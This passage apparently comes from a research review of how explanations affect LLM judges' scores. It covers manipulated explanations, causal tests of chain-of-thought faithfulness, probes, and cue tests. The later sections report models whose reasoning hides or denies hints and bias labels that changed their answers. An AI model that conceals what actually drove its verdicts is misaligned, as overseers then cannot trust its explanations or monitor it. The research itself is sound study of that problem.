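| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues think this is because reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. For example, when asked about the girl in the music video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a consistent account of the wrong woman.

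Claude and DeepSeek became more selective, which doesn't by itself make them better judges. DeepSeek's share of right verdicts rose from 63.4% to 76.2%, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%. Claude scored 84.0%, but it rejected 44% of the correct answers. On GSM8K, 94% of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's share of right verdicts there from 75.2% to 94.6%, even though the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to 87%.

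The reasoning could mislead the stronger judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning, including wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks sound even when its answer is wrong.

To see what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With the sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, DeepSeek was then rejecting nearly every correct answer. Putting the same sentences at the end lowered acceptance less for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. Making the sentences false usually lowered acceptance further.

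### Readier to accept, but no better at judging

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how readily judge models accept an answer separately from how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Fourteen models received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Adding an ordinary explanation lowered the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for correct ones.

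Let $R_w$ and $R_c$ be the shares of wrong and correct answers that a judge rejects, and let $z$ convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then discriminability $d'$ and the criterion $c$ are

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower $c$ means it accepts more readily. With the average rates above, $d'$ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. When Cai and colleagues calculated these values for individual judges, they also found a clear average shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discriminability.

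The same formula explains DeepSeek's result in Tu and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek's $d'$ was 1.49 without the reasoning and 1.40 with it, so the reasoning made the model stricter but no better at telling correct from incorrect. For Qwen3-8B, $d'$ fell from 1.02 to 0.65.

Cai and colleagues also ran two of the controls that a rating study needs. Generic text with no content about the item made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer, so extra text alone doesn't explain the shift. An explanation borrowed from another item pushed all 14 judges strongly towards rejection. This control isn't neutral, because a judge may reject an answer when the explanation doesn't match the item.

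Even among answers they had called "definitely incorrect", judges accepted 36% to 39% when the same answer came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when it came with generic text. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than a plain justification. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by the equivalent of 0.8 to 1.5 points out of 10 when judges used numerical scales or had to reason before their verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were resistant to the explanations on the main test, but Luna's verdicts shifted on a second set of images.

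### When supplied explanations help

In Palta and colleagues' study, GPT-4o could generate an argument for or against any answer, so raters could not tell from the existence of an argument whether the answer was right. Explanations are more useful if they contain information that the judge lacks, which can come from human labels.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, started from texts that people had rated without giving reasons. A reasoning model wrote out its reasoning and rated each text 16 times, and the researchers kept the first explanation whose rating matched the human one. They call these explanations inferred thinking traces and used them in two ways.

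First, they trained a small judge model with 8 billion parameters to write such an explanation and then the rating. Across eight rating tasks, including essays, stories and translations, its average Kendall's tau with human ratings rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the ratings alone gave 0.191. On one task, rating how engaging a story is, the correlation fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

Second, they had a model turn the explanations into clearer rating guidelines. With these, the average correlation for four larger models, including GPT-5, rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and the models agreed more with one another. This fits Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that written criteria help a judge more than its own explanation does. In both uses, the judge received no explanation of the text it was about to rate, so the prompt contained no argument for a particular score.

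A matching rating is weak evidence that the model reasoned as the person did. A model that picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would have a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 attempts. Zhang and colleagues accept that a match doesn't guarantee similar reasoning, and they justify the explanations by their results.

In *AnnoLLM*, He, Lin and colleagues (2023) had tried a simpler version, which they called explain-then-annotate. They first gave ChatGPT a few examples with their correct labels and asked it to explain why each label was right. This step explained only the examples, not the items that needed labels. They then put the examples and explanations into the prompt for new items. The tasks had two possible labels, not a graded scale.

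When judging whether a keyword was relevant to a web search, GPT-3.5 was right 75.6% of the time with four examples that included explanations and 67.8% with eight that didn't. Crowd workers were right 71.5% of the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 72.8% when ChatGPT wrote the explanations without seeing the correct labels, so about three points of the gain depended on knowing the label. On yes/no questions about a passage, explanations raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, but they made the results less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

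### Reasons invented to fit a label

A model asked to justify a given label will usually produce a justification, whether or not a good one exists. In an example from He et al., the search was "google data studio sharepoint", the keyword concerned a tool for moving SharePoint files, and the correct label was "Bad". One of ChatGPT's explanations was that the search didn't mention SharePoint, which is false. The label may still be right, but a model that learns from this example learns a bad reason for it.

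Palta and colleagues' arguments have the same weakness by design. One is that the bedroom is an implausible place to listen to the radio in private because it is "a communal space" in many households. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), an older paper, also reports plain factual errors in a model's explanations, such as "carpets are made of wood".

Invented facts in the explanation can mislead the second step. In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), a small model wrote an explanation of a science question and then answered from the question and the explanation. It was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 81.6% when it answered directly. In 28 of 50 sampled errors, the explanation contained an invented detail, such as which poles of two magnets faced each other. The model couldn't see the picture, and giving it the visual information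 raised accuracy to 85.3%.

Filtering explanations by the rating they lead to doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues also gave a model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone could arrive at it. They then removed the rating from the explanation and kept the explanation only if another model reached the same rating from it. This tests whether an explanation is convincing, but a convincing explanation can be false. Checking each factual claim against the item, as Kraisingkorn and colleagues did with customers' records, is a better safeguard.

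### What text can do and what it did

These experiments show that text in the prompt can move a score, but not that a model's own explanation moved its score in ordinary use. The average effect of explaining first also depends on how often the model would write each explanation, which experiments with supplied text don't measure. For the OpenAI models and correct CommonsenseQA answers, a supporting argument added 0.25 points and an opposing one removed 1.74. If the models' own explanations had similar effects and one in eight opposed the answer, the average rating wouldn't change. If they never wrote an opposing explanation, the average would rise by 0.25 points, and the 1.74-point fall would occur only when a researcher supplied the opposing argument.

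Even a change of the expected size could be misleading, because the explanation may only describe a decision the model had already made. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) raises this possibility, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that models often reason towards an answer they have already settled on. Supplied text may also have less effect in such cases. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision had less influence when the model already strongly preferred an action.

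## Whether a model's own explanation carries its score

In two-step elicitation, an essay can affect its score indirectly, by shaping the model's explanation, or directly, because the second prompt usually contains the essay as well as the explanation. If the effect is mostly direct, the model would have given much the same score without the explanation.

### Direct and mediated effects

A researcher can separate the two routes by exchanging the explanations of two items while leaving the items in place. Let $S(x, x')$ be the mean score when the second prompt contains item $x$ and an explanation that the model wrote for item $x'$:

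$$S(x, x') = \sum_e p(e \mid x')\; \text{E}[s \mid x, e]$$

The difference between the ordinary scores of essays A and B is then

$$S(A,A) - S(B,B) = \big[S(A,A) - S(A,B)\big] + \big[S(A,B) - S(B,B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the mediated effect, because only the explanation changes, and the second is the direct effect, because only the essay changes. Suppose the mean scores are as follows.

| | With A's explanation | With B's explanation |
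|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Essay B | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The essays' scores differ by 1.8 points. The mediated effect is 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2 and the direct effect is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6, so two thirds of the difference passes through the explanation. The two scores in each row would be equal if the explanation had no effect on the score, and the two scores in each column would be equal if the essay had no direct effect.

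The split depends on which essay stays in the prompt. With essay B, exchanging the explanations changes the score by only 1.0. Averaging the two estimates is best, because it also removes a side effect of the exchange. Cai and colleagues found that judges penalize an answer when its explanation belongs to another item. Such a penalty would lower both mismatched scores, 3.0 and 3.4, which would raise one estimate of the mediated effect and lower the other. If the penalty is equal for both scores, it cancels out in the average.

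In *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), Paul, West and colleagues measured both effects on questions with right answers. They had GPT-4 alter each question, for example by changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune, and then swapped the reasoning for the two versions. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell as a result.

| Model and test | Original accuracy | Mediated effect | Direct effect |
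|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |

In arithmetic, ChatGPT's answers followed the reasoning almost entirely, while GPT-4 relied more on the problem itself, probably because it could redo the sums. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 depended on the reasoning more than ChatGPT did, so a stronger model doesn't always depend less on what it has written.

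Researchers have to change the explanation to measure a mediated effect, because reading explanations and scores doesn't show whether the model needed the explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that contains enough information to give the answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. For example, a reader can predict a 5 from an explanation that calls an essay excellent, but the model might have given the 5 without that explanation.

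Another option, used by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, is to have a judge model write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes alone. The score must then depend on the notes, although the model could still have chosen them to suit a verdict it had already reached.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Most later tests derive from four that Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight multiple-choice benchmarks to a chat model with 175 billion parameters and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

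- Cutting the reasoning short: they stopped the text after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer already matches the one given after the full text, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
- Inserting a mistake: they replaced one sentence with a false version and let the model continue from there. A changed answer shows that the model used its reasoning. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the mistake or may have noticed and corrected it.
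- Paraphrasing: another model reworded the start of the reasoning without seeing the question. A loss of accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information hidden from human readers.
- Filler: they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to test whether extra length alone improves accuracy.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and dots never raised it, although Greenblatt's later results show that this no longer holds for every model.

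The results of the other two tests varied widely by task. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
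| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The reasoning had the least effect where the model could already answer without it. But on LogiQA it changed many answers while improving accuracy by only one point. So a model's scores may depend on its explanation even if explaining first doesn't bring them closer to people's ratings.

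Larger models tended to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, dependence also fell as models got larger and as the problems became easier. Lanham and colleagues had expected this, since a model that is already confident of an answer needs written steps less.

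These tests had no independent check, because nobody knew which explanations were faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created one by editing models' knowledge to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. They then tested how well each measure distinguished the two. The filler test worked best overall, though results varied by task and model. Measuring how far a prediction moved generally worked better than recording whether the answer changed.

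That advice suits ratings well, since a printed score can hide a large shift. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of editing a reasoning step by the fall in the log-probability of the original answer:

$$\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $r$ the reasoning and $r^{(i)}$ the reasoning with step $i$ changed. If an edit lowers the probability of a 4 from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still prints a 4, but the measure is log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. A researcher could also use the change in the mean score, which, unlike the log ratio, shows whether the edit raised or lowered the score.

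### Longer reasoning and single sentences

Models trained to reason write far more than four sentences, and a researcher who cuts their text short to find what changed the score can credit the wrong part. Take an explanation with three sentences: "The prose is fluent. Now consider the evidence. The essay offers none." If the researcher asks for a score after each sentence, the mean scores might be 3.6, 3.6 and 2.4, so the last sentence appears to cause the whole drop. But the second sentence may have led to it, because once the model had turned to the evidence, it was almost bound to notice that there was none. If it had turned to the structure instead, it might have ended with a 4.

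Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with this by resampling. At each sentence $S_i$, they let the model continue 100 times with that sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$. They kept the cases where $T_i$ had a different meaning, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$, and compared the distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

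Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because the model writes everything after the change afresh, the measure includes a sentence's effect on later sentences.

They applied it to 20 chains of thought that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 produced on ten hard mathematics problems, with an average length of 144 sentences. When they interrupted the model and forced an answer, sentences containing calculations seemed most important. When they used resampling, the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

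The method suits ratings because the model itself writes every sentence, and the change in the mean score could replace the divergence. Nobody appears to have used it for ratings yet. The mathematics results also come from problems the model solved only 25% to 75% of the time, where different lines of reasoning were most likely to lead to different answers.

Neither readers nor other models can easily spot the important sentences. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), judge models read reasoning and rated how much each step had affected the chance of reaching the final answer. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored no more than 0.08, while measurement noise limited the highest possible score to about 0.6. A sentence that looks like the main reason for a low rating may have had little effect on it.

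Cutting the text short is still useful for finding where an answer stops changing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the text after every step and sorts the steps by whether they contain no guess, a temporary guess or the final guess. Text that comes after the model has settled on its final guess can't have changed the answer in that run, even if it looks thoughtful.

### Editing the reasons for a score

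*How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested numerical scores directly. Its judge models read a summary or story, listed its errors and then gave it a score from 1 to 5. Each entry in the list gave the faulty passage, a comment and a severity from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list, left the text itself in the prompt and asked for the score again.

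The table shows how often the score changed on SummEval, the set of news summaries used in several earlier experiments.

| Edit to the list of errors | Nemotron 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity numbers raised by 2 | 28% | 68% | 51% |
| Comments reworded to sound 2 levels worse | 44% | 60% | 33% |
| Both | 61% | 79% | 68% |
| Both, but 2 levels milder | 56% | 86% | 55% |
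| A critical error added | 66% | 71% | 50% |

The critical error covered the whole text, had the highest severity and came with a comment that it "completely compromises the quality of this text". On a set of stories, the error changed only 19% to 44% of the scores.

Some scores moved in the wrong direction. When Nemotron judged factual consistency, making every error one level milder lowered the score of about 10% of the summaries that originally received a 5. Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that these explanations have limited faithfulness, and that it is usually wrong to infer that a text would have scored lower if its errors had been more severe.

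They also report that the judges responded more to the wording of the comments than to the severity numbers. Their results show this clearly only for edits that made the errors milder, where rewording changed more scores in 15 of 18 comparisons. For edits that made the errors worse, changing the numbers had the larger effect in 11 of 18.

The unchanged scores are hard to interpret because there is no standard for how far a score should move. One slightly worse error doesn't have to turn a 4 into a 3, and a text that already has a 1 can't go lower. The judge can also still see the text, so if a good summary comes with a false claim that it is ruined, keeping the score is sensible, even though the test counts that as unfaithful. On SummEval, changing both the comments and the numbers by two levels moved more than half the scores for every judge, so the lists clearly partly determined the scores.

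In one of the four tests in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), models marked chemistry answers by filling in six to eight true/false rubric entries with fixed weights, then giving the total. Because the weights are fixed, flipping an entry determines exactly how far the total should move. The table shows how often the total matched the model's own rubric, the edited rubric, and both.

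| Model | Own rubric | Edited rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 36% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 64% |
| Average of all 12 models | 63% | 58% | 46% |

Somov and colleagues base their main claim, that models don't reliably use these structures to reach a decision, on the gap between the "own rubric" and "both" columns. But a model can't pass both tests more often than it passes one, so the gap can be large even when editing makes no difference. Qwen3 32B followed edited rubrics as often as its own. If its errors in the two cases were unrelated, it would pass both 73% of the time, close to the actual 75%. A better comparison is between the first two columns, where the average falls by only about five points. Much of the failure is probably poor addition, since most of it disappeared when an external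 program calculated the result.

The results differ when the model can find the answer another way. In a test on computer programs, the models wrote out the value of each variable and then the program's output. The output given by the largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own record of the values 74% of the time but with an edited record only 17% of the time, presumably because the model could work out the output from the program. On the chemistry rubrics, both figures were 83%. An ordinary essay explanation falls between these two cases, since the model can judge the essay directly but has no fixed rule for turning reasons into a number.

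The models also followed edits that made a correct rubric wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. A teacher who corrects a model's rubric may therefore be unable to rely on the mark changing to match. However, the rubrics that needed correcting came from answers the model had already misjudged, so the difference may arise because those answers were harder to mark.

One way to make a grade follow from its reasons is to have software calculate it from them. Terentowicz and colleagues mention TIGERScore, which adds up the penalties for each error. Its scores therefore follow from its explanations, but they agree less well with human judgements.

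The same question applies to explanations by human markers. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) analysed 400 grading records from ten expert tutors who marked 100 narrative essays. They reconstructed the scores from parts of each record. Removing the rubric judgements changed the reconstructed scores substantially, while removing the quoted evidence had little effect. They suggest that the tutors may have added the quotations afterwards as justification.

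The study shows what a reader needs to rebuild a score, not what produced it. A tutor may read a passage, lower the rubric mark for argument because of it, and calculate the score from the rubric. The passage then caused the score, but a reader who has the rubric mark can rebuild the score without the quotation. The study also never asked the tutors to mark an essay again with part of the record changed.

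### Looking inside the model before it explains

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it writes anything. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from these numbers.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used a simple probe for yes/no questions, reading the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

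$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then measured how closely the activations for a new question aligned with the direction $w$. If this alignment predicts the answer with a high AUC, information about the answer was present before the reasoning began.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, well above chance before the reasoning began. On GPQA, which has much harder science questions, the answer became predictable far more gradually. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues found that the written steps mattered least on the easiest tests.

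*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe placed in the middle of the reasoning may detect the answer the model is about to mention, even if the model later rejects it. If the model is about to write "this might look like a 4, but", the activations could indicate a 4 when the final score is a 2. The paper recommends training a second probe to predict the next answer mentioned. In its check on MMLU, the final answer was the stronger signal for Qwen3-8B, so this problem doesn't account for every result.

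No study appears to have decoded a score on a multi-point scale from a model's activations before the model wrote its explanation. Existing probes for graded scores read the activations when the model gives the score. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as they scored summaries. The probes usually agreed with expert ratings better than the models' own scores did. A judge's activations can therefore contain useful information that its score doesn't reflect, but the study doesn't show whether writing an explanation first would make the score reflect more or less of it.

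Even a successful probe for scores couldn't be used to predict how runs on the same essay differ, because the prompt and the activations are identical up to the start of the explanation. In the earlier example, where an essay got mostly 4s after a favourable explanation and mostly 2s after a critical one, a perfect probe could predict the mean of 3.22 but not which runs would end in a 4. It could also predict that good essays will score higher than bad ones, but this would be true even if the explanation carried the whole effect. A probe can therefore show that the model has information about the essay's quality, but exchanging the explanations is what shows how that information reaches the score.

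### How a direct rating forms

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, traced how two judge models, Themis and Prometheus, arrive at a rating from 1 to 5. They inserted one error, such as a wrong name, into a news summary and ran the judge on both versions. They then copied activations from the clean run into the faulty one, a method called activation patching, and measured how much of the clean rating came back:

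$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}$$

If the mean rating $X$ is 4.5 for the clean summary, 2.5 for the faulty one and 3.5 after copying, the effect is 0.5.

In both 32-layer models, the layers below about layer 15 compared the error with its surroundings or with the article and passed the result to the position where the rating would appear. Later layers turned that result into a number, and the rating became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Themis gave some kinds of error more weight than others, rating summaries with a wrong name or a reversed meaning 2 and those with a wrong tense 4.

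These layers are stages in computing one token, so a rating that forms at layer 26 didn't necessarily form late in the text. Both judges gave only a number, so the results apply only to ratings given without an explanation. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that copying activations at one place at a time can miss effects that depend on two places together.

When a model explains before it rates, the explanation can determine the rating before the model writes it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use the probabilities at the verdict token to find out whether a judge had considered other verdicts. This failed because the judge's written reasoning had already settled the verdict, and the verdict token only copied it. The same effect could account for some of the narrow score distributions that Wang and colleagues found after an explanation.

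Asking for a rating can also change what a probe detects. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, after each turn of 100 conversations per model. They trained probes for the same four states and took readings before and after the question. Where a rating and its probe had a significant positive association, the reading before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%.

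Asking the question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. When the researchers shifted the activations along a probe's direction, the ratings usually moved the expected way, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. The models therefore used this information, but a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 cases.

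These were ratings of the models themselves, without explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about essay marks. They do suggest that an experiment on whether models determine their scores in advance should describe the scale in the first prompt. Otherwise, a probe may find little trace of the later score only because the model hasn't yet been told about the rating.

### Unnatural edits, early leanings and idle explanations

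*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests based on altered text are unreliable for language models, because unnatural text can cause behaviour, such as a refusal, that the model wouldn't otherwise show. This objection applies most to rows of dots and invented critical errors. It applies less to swapped explanations, which are natural but may not fit the item, and least to resampling, where the model itself writes all the text about the item it is rating.

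Resampling can also test whether a model's early leaning toward a score settles the final one. Suppose a probe predicts, before the model writes its explanation, that an essay will get a 4. The model may still write that an argument is missing and then give a 2, so the prediction doesn't show that the score is settled. A researcher could generate many explanations for that essay and put each of the most critical ones in a second prompt. If the scores stay near 4, the leaning has probably decided them, but if they fall, the explanation can still change the score.

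An explanation that has no effect on the score can still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning produced after a conclusion is settled isn't necessarily unfaithful. Suppose a model would give an essay a 2 whatever explanation it wrote, and it explains that the essay has no evidence. Replacing the explanation wouldn't change the score, so the mediated effect is zero. But if adding evidence to the essay raises the score to a 4, the explanation was correct about what had kept the score down. To test this, the researcher has to edit the essay instead of the explanation.

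Conversely, an explanation may carry the score while leaving out what shaped the explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took reasoning that failed to mention a hint in the prompt and replaced that reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some cases it did, so reasoning that omitted the hint still carried the answer.

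## Whether explanations name what moved the score

A detail in the prompt can influence the score through the explanation without the explanation mentioning it. Suppose a prompt says that a professor admired an essay, and the model spends two paragraphs praising the essay's structure before giving it a 5. Editing the explanation could show that the model's praise raised the score, but not that the professor's opinion led to the praise. Researchers use cue tests to look for omissions like this.

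### The cue test

In a cue test, the model rates each item twice, once with an irrelevant cue in the prompt and once without it. The researcher keeps the items whose score moved towards the cue and counts how many of their explanations mention it. Let $s_i$ be the score of item $i$ without the cue and $s_i^c$ its score with the cue. If the cue should push scores up, the items that moved are

$$M = \{\, i : s_i^c - s_i \geq 1 \,\}$$

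and the acknowledgement rate is

$$A = \frac{\text{items in } M \text{ whose explanation mentions the cue}}{\text{items in } M}$$

Suppose a model rates 200 essays, and 50 of the scores rise by at least a point when the prompt includes a note that a professor gave the essay a 5. If the explanations for 15 of those 50 scores mention the professor, the acknowledgement rate is 30%.

Some of those 50 scores may have risen by chance. If the researcher repeats the prompt without the note and 10 scores still rise, the note probably caused only about 40 of the 50 changes. The true rate is then 15/40, or 37.5%, if none of the chance cases mentioned the professor, and 5/40, or 12.5%, if they all did. A cue test on ratings therefore needs a repeat run without the cue.

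The test also discards every item whose answer stayed the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases despite a misleading cue, and that many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. With ratings, the cue may have affected some of the discarded items as well, because the probabilities can shift without changing the printed score.

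### From suggested answers to reasoning models

The test became well known through *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning didn't mention the features. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

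In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason, putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it did not mention the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while using one.

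Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. The five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt moved the answer to that option in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning showed it had relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

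DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure, but this doesn't show that models have become more open since 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model itself may have changed.

How researchers detect an acknowledgement also matters. Young's second method searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and asked a panel of three models only about cases where none appeared. The table compares the two methods.

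| What the hint told the model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

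Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, but by word search the professor hint is acknowledged most often. A model that writes "the professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" has mentioned the hint without admitting that it relied on it. The method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is first by word search and seventh by Claude's judgement.

A word search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler reason may be that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves little room to mention the hint. Either way, the gap matters for ratings, because a user who asks a reasoning model to explain a score may see only the reply.

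### Judge models and misleading labels

The best-known cue tests on judge models measured choices between two texts, not scores. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with an invented source (expert, human, language model or unknown) or date (1950 or 2025), then swapped the labels.

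GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. At least 30 of its 100 choices therefore changed with the labels. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" lowered the figure from 62% to 44%. No explanation from either model, under any label, gave the label as a reason.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for two kinds of label on the stories. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first story before and after the swap. A positive shift means the judge favoured the newer text or the educated author.

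| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The study's title is too strong, though. On the Reddit answers, Qwen mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma in 58%. These percentages cover all the explanations, including those for choices that didn't change. 100% isn't the ideal, because if a label decides 30% of a judge's choices, a judge that mentioned it exactly when it mattered would do so in about 30% of its explanations.

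A judge can also mention a label without using it. Qwen's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity for 46% of the Reddit answers, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a similar result for citations. Explanations from judges, including GPT-5.5, sometimes mentioned that one answer cited sources, but the judges still rated the answers as tied. Researchers should therefore check whether mentions are more common among items whose judgments changed than among those whose judgments didn't.

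In both of these label studies, the model chose first and then gave a short reason, so the studies tested justifications of a choice it had already made. In two-step elicitation, the explanation comes before the rating and is usually longer. It might mention the cue more often, or it might just include more reasons other than the cue.

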